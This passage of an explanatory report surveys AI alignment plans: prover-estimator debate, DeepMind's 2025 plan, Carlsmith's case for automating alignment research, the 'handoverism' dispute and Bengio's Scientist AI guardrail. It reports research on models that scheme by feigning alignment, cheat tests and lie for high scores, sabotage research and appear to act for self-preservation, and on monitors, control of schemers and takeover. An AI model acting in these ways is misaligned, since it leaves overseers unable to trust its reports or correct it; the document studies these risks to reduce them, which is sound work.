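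An argument for a false conclusion might have 100 steps, one of them wrong (these figures are also invented). In the original form of debate, the honest opponent has to choose a step to challenge. If it can only guess, it finds the error 1% of the time. Otherwise, the judge examines a sound step and the dishonest debater wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments had appeared naturally in earlier experiments, so developers cannot assume that only a very capable, deceptive model would use them. A long assessment of a new model's safety could contain the same kind of error.

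Three of the authors had previously proposed a form of debate that avoids the problem by requiring the whole argument to be written out in terms a person could judge. For the software change, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of code works. The documentation would have to answer every plausible criticism in advance, which would take away most of the saved effort that made debate attractive.

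Prover-estimator debate keeps the short path but changes the opponent's role. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the opponent, called the estimator, assigns each one a probability of being true. The prover must then pick a probability it considers wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. The prover now has to locate the mistake, and the estimator wins if neither side can find one.

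In the example, the estimator can give each of the 100 steps a 99% chance of being right. The argument needs every step, and if the chances are independent, the chance that all of them are right is only about 37% (0.99 to the power of 100). The prover has therefore failed to establish its conclusion. To defend the argument, it would have to show that one of the estimates is wrong, but 99% is the right estimate for a debater that does not know where the error is.

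Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, with this method, an honest prover with a suitable argument can win against any dishonest estimator. They also prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using about as much computation as the prover does. The second result matters more for obfuscated arguments, because in earlier versions the honest side could need an impossible amount of computation to win.

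A suitable argument has to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its smaller claims have little effect on the conclusion. A chain of 100 correct steps is not stable. The estimator could again give every step 99%, and the prover would have little to challenge because each estimate would be off by only one percentage point. Overlapping evidence is more stable. If a conclusion needs only 60 of 100 tests to be valid, reducing each test's probability from 100% to 99% barely changes the conclusion's probability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think people should be suspicious anyway of arguments that depend on the exact combination of many rough judgements.

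If the prover cannot find a stable argument for a true claim, it loses. Rejecting a true claim is safer than accepting a false one, but it could hinder alignment research, where an important argument about a future system might be a long chain of reasoning with no overlapping evidence. Developers would then have to reject good work or judge it some other way.

An early version of the proof had a subtle error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. The last three of the paper's six authors found and fixed the error. The corrected definition, in the July 2026 version, limits changes in each smaller claim's overall probability, whereas the earlier one used probabilities conditional on other claims. The theorem also assumes a judge who answers simple questions correctly. Experiments are needed to show whether training real language models this way would make them honest.

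### What people would learn from interpretability

Under the 2025 plan, researchers could use interpretability to check whether a model is only pretending to be aligned, to check whether its written reasoning matches its internal computation, and to find out why a model misbehaved. In a debate, an AI could use interpretability tools to argue that its opponent is misleading the judge.

How much people need to understand about a model depends on what they are using interpretability for. A researcher investigating a failure can work with rough evidence because she can test her explanation afterwards. Certifying a model as safe would require much greater confidence, and perhaps knowledge of the algorithms it uses as well as the concepts it represents. Shah and colleagues thought interpretability was very far from providing that confidence. At the other extreme, a monitor that detects unusual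 internal activity can be useful even if nobody can interpret what it detects.

These uses can conflict. Shah and colleagues warn that if developers use an interpretability tool in a debate and then use the debate's verdict as a training reward, they can no longer trust the tool as an independent check. Leike had made the same argument at OpenAI.

In the published paper, interpretability takes up pages 92 to 102, amplified oversight pages 71 to 78, and the possible acceleration of AI progress pages 31 to 35. Automated safety research has no section of its own. This is roughly what one would expect from a plan that puts human judgement first, but page counts are weak evidence of priorities. Interpretability gets more space than oversight partly because Shah and colleagues survey so many techniques, although they call the field nascent and make oversight the first step of their plan. Page counts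 also don't measure staff or computing power. And Shah and colleagues assign most future safety work to AI in only a few sentences, in the pages on their assumptions.

### When AI would take over safety research

Shah and colleagues considered their plan most similar to Anthropic's 2023 core views, but with much more emphasis on robust training, monitoring and security. They contrasted it with OpenAI's 2022 plan to automate alignment research. They agreed that developers should automate this research when feasible, but saw automation "as a way to accelerate alignment research, rather than as the primary aim".

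This comparison was already somewhat out of date. OpenAI's latest safety statement no longer included an automated alignment researcher, and by 2025 Bowman, a senior researcher at Anthropic, had proposed giving AI much of the hardest alignment work. Google DeepMind's plan was therefore closer to what Anthropic had written in 2023 than to Bowman's proposal.

Shah and colleagues also disagree with Leike about automation less than it seems. They expected AI to assist researchers at first and then take on increasingly complex tasks. Eventually, they thought, AI would have to do "the vast majority of the cognitive labor" in AI safety to keep pace with advancing capabilities. The difference is mainly in what to build first. Leike wanted oversight methods to train an automated researcher, whereas Shah and colleagues wanted them for very capable AI in general and noted that developers could adapt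 them to a system that does safety research.

Google DeepMind sets no date for the change and no test that an AI would have to pass first. The timing would depend on how fast AI develops, and especially on whether automated AI research leads to runaway progress.

To judge whether this could happen, Shah and colleagues use a model from economics. They assume that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that more efficient software means more research. If A is the efficiency of the software, then

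growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

Here λ measures how much progress extra research brings, and β measures how quickly further improvements become harder to find. If the ratio r = λ/β is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come faster, and if r is below 1, progress slows down. When β is 1, doubling the software's efficiency raises its growth rate by about 15% if r is 1.2 and lowers it by about 11% if r is 0.83.

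The best data come from computer chess, where researchers have estimated r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. In several other fields, including computer vision, the typical estimate is above 1, but the difference is not statistically significant. Shah and colleagues concluded that runaway progress was plausible enough to plan for. They also pointed out that leaving out the computing power needed for experiments biases the model's growth estimates upward, while assuming a fixed stock of chips biases them downward.

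Shah and colleagues also assume that capabilities will grow fairly smoothly with computing power and research effort, which lets developers try out safety methods on one generation of AI before building the next. Filan questioned how this would work if progress became very fast in calendar time. Under the 2025 plan, AI would do much of the safety work too, so even if the next generation arrived after a few weeks, AI systems could put as much thought into preparing for it as people now do over a much longer period.

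This answer works better for research than for human understanding, because human reviewers would have no more time than before. Shah and colleagues recognised that the transition would be a time of higher risk, when people would have to make decisions quickly and would need efficient ways to verify AI's safety research. They hoped that amplified oversight, interpretability, stress tests and safety cases would help, but acknowledged that their plan did not fully cover a future in which automated researchers develop the safety measures.

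Automating alignment research could also complicate training safe models. Text about misaligned AI may teach models to behave that way, so developers might remove it from the training data. But models trained without it could be worse at alignment research, which depends on knowing how AI goes wrong. Shah and colleagues suggested training a separate version for that research and placing stronger safeguards on it.

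### The shift towards Gemini

In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) write that Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team is "fully in the midgame" and now focuses more on getting its methods into Google's products. They still recommend the 2025 paper as the best account of the team's overall vision.

The team previously avoided working on the current priorities for Gemini because such work took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. It now has a research area called Deep Alignment, which looks for improvements that should carry over to future models and works with the Gemini teams to implement them. Shah and Farquhar think today's models are probably similar enough to those that will greatly accelerate AI research for the improvements to carry over. Choices made now may also affect how later models turn out. And if powerful AI arrives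 soon, near-future Gemini models could themselves drive AI research, so developers would have to align those models.

This reasoning is close to Bowman's view that developers should first make their automated researchers trustworthy. But Shah and Farquhar do not set out a plan for Gemini to run alignment research. They mostly describe AI assisting researchers. Some agents compare versions of a model so that researchers can quickly see how a safety technique changed its behaviour. Another system, Gram, tests models for a tendency to sabotage their work and tries to find the cause.

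DeepMind's interpretability team has also changed direction. In 2024 it concentrated on sparse autoencoders, the tool Anthropic used to find features in Claude. After getting mostly negative results on practical tasks, the team moved most of its effort to other methods. It helped build probes, which are simple detectors trained on a model's internal activity, into Gemini's defences against misuse. A probe can flag a request that looks dangerous without showing how the model processes it, so this work improves safety without adding much to human understanding.

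The team's work on model forensics, by contrast, is meant to explain behaviour, with researchers investigating suspicious actions to find out whether the model had bad intentions. In one case, a model seemed to be trying to preserve itself, but they traced its behaviour to ambiguous instructions. The team also prioritises reading models' reasoning. Shah and Farquhar argue that on hard tasks a model needs its written reasoning to succeed, so the text has to contain useful information, even if models often misdescribe their reasoning on easy tasks. They are also preparing for models whose reasoning people can no longer read, the problem Pachocki reported at OpenAI two months later. Their next safeguard would then be AI control.

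The team's oversight research still focuses mainly on debate. Most of the effort now goes into experiments, but the team has not published them, so outsiders cannot yet tell how well debate works on its models. The team has published a study of how AI can help people check facts, which found that extra detail can lead people to trust the AI too much.

The team is also exploring an alternative called MONA for cases where the overseer would miss a problem. For example, an agent that writes both a program and its tests might learn to write easy tests so that the program passes. Under MONA, an overseer rewards each step according to how useful it looks as part of a longer plan, and the agent gets no reward for what the step makes possible later. Easy tests get little reward because they do not look useful, even if the overseer never notices that they would help the program pass. MONA is similar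 to Anthropic's process-oriented learning. It requires more human understanding than debate does, because the agent has an incentive to follow only long-term plans whose benefits the overseer can recognise.

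## Independent plans to hand alignment research to AI, and the objections

Google DeepMind's plan does not specify what an AI would have to prove before it took over safety research. Several researchers outside the big developers have tried to work this out, and Joe Carlsmith gave one of the fullest answers in two essays published in 2025. He had spent years on AI safety research at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, and later joined Anthropic, where, according to Transformer, he helps shape Claude's "constitution".

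### Two feedback loops

In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, AI systems help build more capable systems, which speed up the work further. In the other, AI systems that people can use safely help make the next ones safe. He fears that the first loop will run on AI labour while the second still depends on a few slow human researchers. He expects that to end in disaster unless alignment turns out to be easy or developers hold back a great deal.

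The second loop covers more than alignment research. AI could improve cybersecurity, so that a rogue system has fewer computers to escape to. It could also forecast risks or help governments verify that others are keeping to an agreed limit. These uses could give people the evidence and means to stop building more powerful systems, as well as ways to make those systems safe. Carlsmith considers automated alignment research the most important of them.

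Carlsmith wants developers to make the most of a "sweet spot", a period when AI is capable enough to help enormously with safety but, given the precautions around it, cannot disempower humanity. Delay is worth more in this period than earlier because developers can use AI for safety work during the extra time. After this period, AI systems could take over, and developers would have to trust them not to. Carlsmith doesn't think this settles when to slow down. Slowing down early might make it easier to do so again, and he thinks people are right to doubt a company that races ahead and promises to slow down at the last moment.

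The sweet spot may not exist, since AI could become dangerous before it becomes very useful. Developers could also pass through it too quickly to benefit, or fail to get good work out of the systems they have. A commenter on the essay pointed out that every developer has its own limit on what it can build safely, and that humanity's survival depends on all of them staying within their limits. A careful company gains little by staying in its sweet spot if a careless one does not stay in its own. Carlsmith replied that he had discussed this complication in an earlier essay and had deliberately chosen a simpler model.

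### A researcher with supervisors

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith sets the target of an AI that safely does every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He calls this an "alignment MVP", adapting Leike's phrase "minimum viable product".

Carlsmith argues that an alignment MVP is a better target than superintelligence. An aligned superintelligence could do alignment research, so it would itself be an alignment MVP. Building an MVP therefore can't be harder than aligning a superintelligence, and Carlsmith thinks it is much easier. An MVP would probably help people align a superintelligence sooner if they could do it unaided, and might make it possible if they couldn't.

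This shows that one task is no harder than the other, but not that either is possible. Carlsmith quotes a 2024 objection from Connor Leahy and his co-authors that a strategy of this kind "never pays the cost of alignment". In their view, such plans rely on AI helpers without explaining how the helpers became trustworthy. Carlsmith spends most of his second essay on that problem.

People could keep checking the research after they had an MVP. Carlsmith uses "hand-off" only for the point at which people no longer play a meaningful role in ensuring that the research is safe and good. Before then, AI could do all the research without waiting for approval, while people evaluated it as it appeared and stepped in if they found a problem in time. He thinks such supervision could in principle continue even when the AI researchers were significantly better than any human.

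Carlsmith added in a comment that developers don't need to hand off alignment research to AI until people can no longer contribute meaningfully to it. In practice, he expects developers to weigh the extra safety of waiting against the disadvantage of falling behind competitors. People could therefore stop checking the work while their checks are still useful.

Josh Clymer's *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025) is about a different milestone, which Carlsmith describes as an AI that people trust to replace human researchers. That requires stronger evidence than an MVP does, because human oversight may provide part of an MVP's safety. In a hypothetical example, an AI makes a serious error in 5 of every 100 studies, and human reviewers catch four of the five, so one gets through. Without the reviewers, all five would get through, so the AI would have to make one-fifth as many serious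 errors just to keep the risk the same. Tests of the AI and its reviewers working together can't show that the AI has improved that much.

Carlsmith also outlines a strategy he associates with Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, though he was not sure they would accept his wording. Developers would reach the sweet spot, stay there as long as possible, learn to get useful safety work from their AI, and have it do a great deal of that work. They would hope the situation is much better afterwards.

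Under this strategy, developers in the sweet spot rely on the AI having no way to take over, so they can use it without first proving that its motives are good. To move on safely, they need good evidence about those motives, because a stronger system could take over if it chose to. The strategy sets no date or level of capability at which human checking ends. Greenblatt told Transformer that companies expect to hand safety work to AI anyway because they fear that humanity will otherwise get "left in the dust". Carlsmith refers readers to Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety group Apollo Research, for other technical and policy measures that might help.

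### Evidence about the work and about the worker

Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating a piece of work and evaluating the process that produced it. A detailed, consistent alibi is good evidence only if the suspect could not have invented it, and a superintelligent suspect could have. Similarly, a manager whose code review catches only innocent mistakes can still rely on it if she has good reason to think the programmer isn't hiding bugs.

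Researchers usually have some reason to think their colleagues are trying to do good work, but less reason to think so of an AI, even one that writes equally good papers. So the evidence that would justify checking an AI's work less has to come partly from studying the AI itself.

One way to gain trust in an AI's answers when people can't check them is to test how its behaviour generalizes. If people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, they can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2, which gives them some idea of how it would do on level 3. Another way is to train a model to imitate a trusted top researcher very closely. Carlsmith leaves open whether that would work, since there may be too little of any one person's writing to learn from and none of it records their unspoken thoughts. Interpretability could also help by showing what the model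 is trying to do.

A scheming AI, which pretends to be aligned to gain power, could pass the generalization test by behaving well at every level people can grade. Carlsmith therefore gives special weight to detecting and preventing scheming. If people can't do this, they need very strong ways to check the work itself, and checking is hardest where they would most like to rely on trust.

### Can people recognise good alignment research?

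Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that people can reliably judge alignment research done by AI. In remarks that Carlsmith quotes, he says that members of the effective altruism movement, which has long debated AI risk, spent ten years arguing about whether to believe him or the researcher Paul Christiano. They couldn't work out who was right, even though both men are human and, he believes, honest. If AIs did the research, people would be checking the results of "aliens who are possibly lying".

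Carlsmith accepts that this disagreement is a problem. If experts disagree about which research is good, it is unclear whose standards an AI would have to meet. Zvi Mowshowitz reports a newer result that shows the same difficulty. Scores on TASTE, Anthropic's test of taste in AI safety research, have declined over time when a shortcut that models could use is removed, and some have fallen below chance. A model with no taste would score at about chance, so those models must disagree with the answer key in some consistent way. Mowshowitz suggests that they may disagree about research philosophy. The scores don't establish whether the models or the people who wrote the answers have better judgement.

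Carlsmith bases his reply on his distinction between experimental and conceptual research. He thinks people judge experiments well because they can test an idea against new data, and some alignment work has a number to improve, such as how often a model cheats. He considers fields weaker when they lack this advantage, such as neuroscience, where access to the brain is limited, and economics, where researchers often can't run controlled experiments. He worries most about overall safety strategies and ideas that nobody can test yet. Yudkowsky makes an exception for interpretability, where he thinks people can verify good results. So they disagree partly about how much of the necessary work is conceptual.

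Carlsmith is "cautiously optimistic" that people can build an alignment MVP without major conceptual advances that can't be tested. Once people have automated experimental research, they could run huge numbers of experiments on debate, interpretability and detecting scheming. The resulting tools might help people judge conceptual work. He admits that these tools are harder to test on questions resembling philosophy, because there are no agreed right answers.

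This reply is weakest when people must decide whether to trust the MVP. Carlsmith says that a safety case for an MVP is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one judgement about risk. Relying on the MVP for much of that judgement would be circular, so people would have to make it themselves or with help from weaker systems that they already had reason to trust. Bowkis and colleagues expected the most serious undetected errors in this kind of assessment.

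Carlsmith acknowledges that we also can't learn much about deliberate sabotage from the record of ordinary science. He asks whether Einstein, or a team of Einsteins, could have led physicists to false theories if the physicists had been watching for sabotage. He thinks experiments would limit what a saboteur could do, but doesn't claim to know the answer.

Transformer cites a discouraging case from neuroscience. A high-profile 2006 paper helped establish the theory that a type of amyloid protein causes Alzheimer's disease. The paper contained clear evidence of fraud, yet the theory guided the field for nearly 20 years. Experiments were slow to correct the problem, even though researchers could measure what they were studying. Correction might come sooner in AI, where experiments run much faster than in biology, but Transformer warns that a field run by machines could also go badly wrong within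 months.

Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that every company wants to solve the evaluation problem, because AI that produces bad business strategies or cancer research costs its developer money. But researchers in those fields can usually try again after a failed experiment, and developers may not get a second attempt if a safety case is flawed. Developers may also automate AI research long before biology, in which case solutions to the evaluation problem could come too late. A reader of Carlsmith's essay added that companies can ultimately measure progress in AI capabilities by revenue, whereas people can measure alignment only by their own faulty judgement. If so, alignment research may be harder to automate, however much effort goes into it.

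### Would a capable researcher already be dangerous?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who also leads the institute, make a second objection. They think an AI able to do the hardest research would already be dangerous, even if people could judge that research perfectly.

Soares broadly accepts Holden Karnofsky's account of his view, which is that to do certain kinds of research well, a mind has to keep asking what it is trying to achieve and why. People who do this sometimes discover that they care about something different from what they had assumed. On this account, an AI might do the same, and there would be no specific reason to expect the aims it reached through reflection to suit humanity. Yudkowsky thinks the threshold for such reflection is fairly low. He doubts that developers could successfully train an AI "actress" to simulate him without it starting to reflect on itself in this way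 and becoming dangerous.

Carlsmith gives three answers to this objection. First, the earliest AIs that do useful research may not be schemers. In 2025 he thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were scheming, and he reasoned that if powerful AI arrived soon, it would probably resemble them. Second, alignment research as a field has a long-term goal, but an AI that checks one experiment doesn't need one. Third, the objection implies strong predictions about what science people can do with AI that isn't scheming.

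If early systems would otherwise scheme, developers might be able to detect or prevent it. As a last resort, they could try to get good work from systems they believe are scheming, while preventing them from escaping or manipulating staff. Carlsmith calls this scary and thinks developers heading toward it should first look for another plan. Developers who used such systems would need to verify that the AI had neither sabotaged its work nor withheld its best ideas, which is more feasible for experiments and mathematical proofs than for conceptual arguments. The aim would be to learn enough to rule out scheming in later systems.

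Evidence from 2026 makes the first answer less reassuring. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and even manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He thinks the attack on Hugging Face followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and did not aim to take over completely.

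A model that cheats to get a high score isn't necessarily scheming in Carlsmith's sense, because it may have no long-term plan for gaining power. Yudkowsky and Soares can't count it as clear support for their theory, since they expected the danger to come from reflection. But such a model is a problem for a plan that relies on AI to do honest research, because it will produce research that looks better than it is. People therefore need to check the work closely even if nobody finds a scheming model.

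Christiano also describes AI as having already automated mathematics. This only partly tests the prediction about science, because mathematicians can often check a proof without trusting its author, and proving a given theorem doesn't require an AI to examine its ultimate goals. The research Soares has in mind is more open-ended.

Alignment research may also be riskier than other research because of its subject. Yudkowsky points out that an AI doing it would have to think about AI design, human psychology, game theory, computer security and how AI systems fail. An AI that studied only biology, perhaps to make people more intelligent, would need fewer dangerous skills, though he expects even that to end badly. Carlsmith agrees that the wider range of topics is a disadvantage. But most leading models have already been trained on internet text about these subjects, so keeping them away from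 alignment research would remove only some of the risk. He thinks the extra risk from having them do it is worth accepting.

### Does the understanding have to be human?

According to a summary from early 2024 that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares believed that humanity should not try to align superintelligence until people have become smarter, for example by uploading human minds to computers. Those smarter people would then do the alignment research. Carlsmith thinks this would require something like a sustained global pause, because it would probably take a long time.

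Part of the case for this view is that people may need to understand a superintelligence extremely well, much as rocket engineers have to understand rockets. Carlsmith agrees that someone would need a deep understanding, but not that it has to be a human. By that stage AI systems would be building the superintelligence, so they could understand it instead. He also expects much of the understanding to come from experiments, as it did for rockets and nuclear reactors.

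None of the companies openly concedes this much in its plan. Leike wanted some people to keep trying to understand the AI's aims at a high level, and Pachocki called keeping people involved a central challenge. Carlsmith's answer could be right about safety and still leave people unable to judge the system they were about to rely on. He lists a related concern himself, that delegating safety work might weaken people's grasp of the world and make them more dependent on AI, even if the AI did what they intended.

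### Time, money and tedious work

Carlsmith says he worries more directly about practical failures than about alignment research being too hard to automate in principle. Alignment is a young field, so developers have few examples of excellent work to train on and few experts to give feedback. Automating any job also takes a lot of tedious, specialised effort, such as building the right tools and fixing the training, and a company may not bother if the result doesn't help its products. AI could learn to improve AI capabilities well before it can do useful alignment research. A developer might also build an excellent automated researcher and then fail to give it enough chips or time.

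OpenAI's superalignment team reportedly couldn't get the computing power it asked for, which shows that such failures are quite possible. Carlsmith has no clever solution. He thinks companies have to do the work and spend the money. He also thinks slowing down would still be extremely valuable even after they had successfully automated the research, because doing a great deal of alignment research in a hurry, during very rapid AI progress, would be extremely dangerous.

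He considers three alternatives: hoping that alignment is easy or that powerful AI is far off, pausing AI development worldwide for a long time, and using AI to develop digital copies of human brains that could do the research quickly. He doesn't think it wise to count on any of them, which explains why he accepts so many risks in the plan he prefers. That judgement is about politics as much as technology, so someone more hopeful about a global pause could accept everything he says about evaluation and still oppose his plan.

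### The dispute over "handoverism"

In late 2026 a public argument broke out over whether AI developers expect their systems to end up in charge of much more than research, an idea critics called "handoverism". Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI and previously advised the White House on AI, made the accusation in a lecture at Harvard on 22 October, according to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the "Human Chauvinism" Trap of AI*.

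OpenAI published an adapted version as *The Silent Consensus*. In it, Ball describes a vision of the future that he finds common in the technology industry but rarely stated openly. He imagines a company whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts, allocate the money and make the goods. If people only slow the company down, its owners have a strong reason to give up control to the AI systems. When this happens across the economy, competition forces people to give up control of the economy, and they may lose political power as well. Ball accepts that people might live very well in such a world, but he objects to the end of "human primacy".

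Ball was speaking for himself. OpenAI printed a disclaimer with the essay, and Ball (2026) had already announced in *Introducing Intelligence Age* that posts on his team's blog would give only their authors' views. The Harvard Salient reported that he wanted people to stop creating the kinds of AI that could cause serious problems, to restrict information about AI to a trusted few, and perhaps to nationalise the industry. Keeping power in human hands leaves open which humans would hold it, and the Salient's writer objected that these measures would leave a few companies, presumably including OpenAI, with a monopoly.

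Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, took a similar position in November. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes him saying that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". He thought avoiding a handover would probably require the whole industry to change course.

Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that executives at other leading companies were resisting what it called a common view inside Anthropic, that humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the report at length, thinks its phrase "top AI executives" largely means OpenAI. He also calls the framing uncharitable at best, because people already give AI some decisions whenever they ask it to write a program.

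Amodei denied the charge in a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to "surrender human free will" to AI, and wrote that handing government to AI would be a terrible idea. He argued that people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for more efficient government, whether by an autocrat or by AI. Mowshowitz confirms that this matches Amodei's other public statements. The closest thing to a counterexample he found was a slide from a 2023 presentation on Anthropic's scaling policy, which Amodei did not present and which Mowshowitz doubts had full company approval.

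### Handing over research and handing over power

Amodei complained that his critics confuse having AI govern the world with having it do specific tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug. He thinks automating such tasks is often desirable, though it can eliminate jobs or take away activities that people would rather keep.

He treats AI research as a special case because using AI too autonomously to build its successors could make progress faster than people can control, and he thinks society may want to limit that use. He added that Anthropic had said in early November that it did not think Claude could safely create successive leading models by itself, without people properly supervising or understanding the work. He wrote that AI is an "incredibly valuable tool" for alignment research, but that developers have to use it with caution because they may not be able to trust its work.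 His position rules out giving AI political authority and, for now, full control of its own development, but would still allow AI to do most alignment research under supervision.

Each kind of handover can happen without the other. A company could stop checking its AI's alignment research while elected governments still decided which systems it could release. Or human researchers could read every paper an AI wrote while businesses and ministries gradually handed their decisions to AI, as in Ball's scenario. But handing over alignment research makes handing over these other decisions more likely. If AI designs the next system, tests it and writes the safety case, officials may have the legal power to reject the system but no independent grounds for doing so.

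Jan Leike also rejects handoverism, according to Mowshowitz. This is consistent with his plan to build an automated researcher that his team would trust more than itself, as long as the team would trust it with alignment research and not with government. It leaves open when his team would stop checking the research.

Mowshowitz describes a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak for keeping people in control permanently. People would use AI to monitor and control other AI, and aligned systems would stay far enough ahead to keep misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. AI would have a large role in safety but not the final authority. Barak doesn't think the world is on course to achieve this. Mowshowitz adds that the proposal needs a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

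Mowshowitz concludes that no AI company has a real alternative to handing over control to AI. He writes that most company leaders know people don't want this, so they talk vaguely about democracy and hope that someone, possibly the AI, will work out the details. Every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence. He presents this as his own assessment and has invited companies to show him a better plan.

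The published plans mostly support his claim as it applies to superintelligence. Amodei says what he wants people to keep, but not how they would keep it once AI was far more capable than they were, and Barak's proposal depends on a speed limit that nobody knows how to impose. The claim is weaker for the systems that come before superintelligence. Carlsmith's alignment MVP would work under human supervision, and a developer that accepted Amodei's limits would not let AI build its successors alone. These arrangements might not last under competition. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" noted that opposing handoff in principle is easy, but that for decades the best predictor of an organisation's success has been going along with the growth of machines.

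If competition gradually reduces human checking, people outside the companies may not notice. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo Research has warned about the risks of handoff and wants the government to get much better information quickly, through reports on how much of the relevant work companies have automated. The automation figures that Anthropic and OpenAI already publish don't show how much of their alignment research people still check.

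## Independent plans that keep people in charge of the research

Plans to hand alignment research to AI need good evidence about an AI agent's motives, and people may not be able to get it. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, would avoid the problem by building a system that has no goals of its own. Other researchers want to build tools that improve human decisions, find mathematical explanations of what AI systems do, or train AI to work with people.

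### An AI that explains and predicts

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) traces the danger to the two main ways of training AI. Reinforcement learning rewards a system for reaching goals, and almost any goal is easier to reach if the system gains power and avoids shutdown. Training on human text teaches a system to imitate people, who have goals of their own and sometimes lie to achieve them.

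The "Scientist AI" proposal is based on the claim that dangerous agency requires intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goals. The proposed system would have the intelligence, very little ability to act, and no goals. It has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the available data and estimates how probable each one is. An inference machine then uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. It keeps no memory between questions.

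The system has to learn from human text without adopting the opinions in it, so it treats a sentence as evidence that someone wrote it and leaves the truth of the sentence as a separate unknown. If a company writes that its model is safe, the data show only that the company made the claim. Possible causes of the claim include the model's safety and the company's wish to sell the model.

People would still run the research. The AI would suggest theories and the experiments most likely to distinguish between them, and people would carry out the experiments and add the results to the data. For example, suppose two explanations for a model's perfect record on honesty tests are equally likely: the model is honest, or it recognises the tests. Researchers would learn nothing from repeating the same tests. A disguised test would be more useful if an honest model had a 90% chance of passing it and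 a test-recognising model only 20% (invented figures). A pass would raise the probability of honesty from 50% to 82%, and a failure would lower it to 11%.

Bengio and his co-authors would use a Scientist AI to study whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent and, if so, how. They think asking an agent for help with this is risky, because it might propose code with hidden back doors that serve its own aims. A Scientist AI would express its theories as logical statements, and people could ask it to justify any of them in more detail. This would keep the AI an assistant, though it would do much of the theorising.

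### Estimating the chance of harm

Bengio and his colleagues expect companies to build agents anyway, so they also propose using a Scientist AI as a guardrail that checks an agent's actions before they take effect. A rule such as "do not endanger the public" can mean several things, so the guardrail estimates the probability that an action would violate at least one plausible interpretation of the rule. It rejects the action if that probability is above a set limit.

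Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a mathematical version for a system that answers questions. People specify a harmful event, H. The system estimates the probability of H if it releases an answer and if it withholds it, and compares the two:

increase in risk = logit P(H | answer released) − logit P(H | answer withheld)

Here logit p = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. The system withholds the answer if the increase in logit p reaches a chosen threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and releasing an answer would raise the chance of a disaster from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. The increase in logit p is about 1.1, so the system withholds the answer.

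Log-odds are sensitive to small changes in the probability of rare events, which is useful when the event is a catastrophe, but they are less sensitive when harm is already fairly likely. An answer that raised the chance of harm from 30% to 31% would score only about 0.05 and pass the same threshold, although it would add 50 times as much probability of harm. Designers would need a much lower threshold for such cases. Small increases can also add up, so the 2026 paper sets a separate limit on the total extra risk from all answers.

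The comparison also assumes that withholding an answer is safe, which might not be true during a cyberattack or a medical emergency. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need separate analysis. They also leave people to choose H, the definition of harm. They acknowledge that a definition strong enough to withstand a powerful optimiser would arguably solve alignment by itself, but they think an imperfect one is good enough here because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis.

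A guardrail of this kind suits actions better than research findings. If an agent tries to delete a company's backups, the possible harm is fairly direct. A flawed safety study does harm only if people later rely on it, perhaps when they release a different model. For research, asking the Scientist AI whether the study's conclusion is true would make more sense.

### Could the predictor itself be dangerous?

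A predictor with the goal of causing a disaster could underestimate the risk of one. Bengio and colleagues reply that it would usually have to do so consistently across many questions, and that few possible predictors would make such coordinated errors. Training would not favour those few, because the system would learn from fixed data and developers would never reward it for what happened after people used its answers.

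Their main theorem gives an upper limit:

probability of training a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If all randomly initialised predictors were sorted into groups with similar scores on the training objective, R would be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. These figures are also invented.

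*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a press release from LawZero, the non-profit Bengio set up to develop the idea, says the chance of training a dangerous system is extremely small under clearly stated conditions. This claim depends mostly on the conditions, because the inequality follows almost directly from the definitions of C and R and is reassuring only if both are small. Bengio and colleagues give theoretical reasons to think they are. R would be hard to check by experiment, because randomly initialised networks almost never predict well, so there would be hardly any accurate ones to examine.

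The argument does not cover deliberate misuse, agents that people build on top of the predictor, or errors caused by too little data. Bengio and colleagues specify what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but they do not provide a finished algorithm for it. The predictor might also have knowledge that it cannot express in words, which would make its explanations incomplete.

### Competing with agents

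The main practical objection is that agents will outcompete a system that only predicts, because companies want AI that does the work. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues accept that competition favours more autonomous systems, and say only global coordination can solve this. They hope countries will agree on regulation more easily if safer systems can provide many of AI's benefits.

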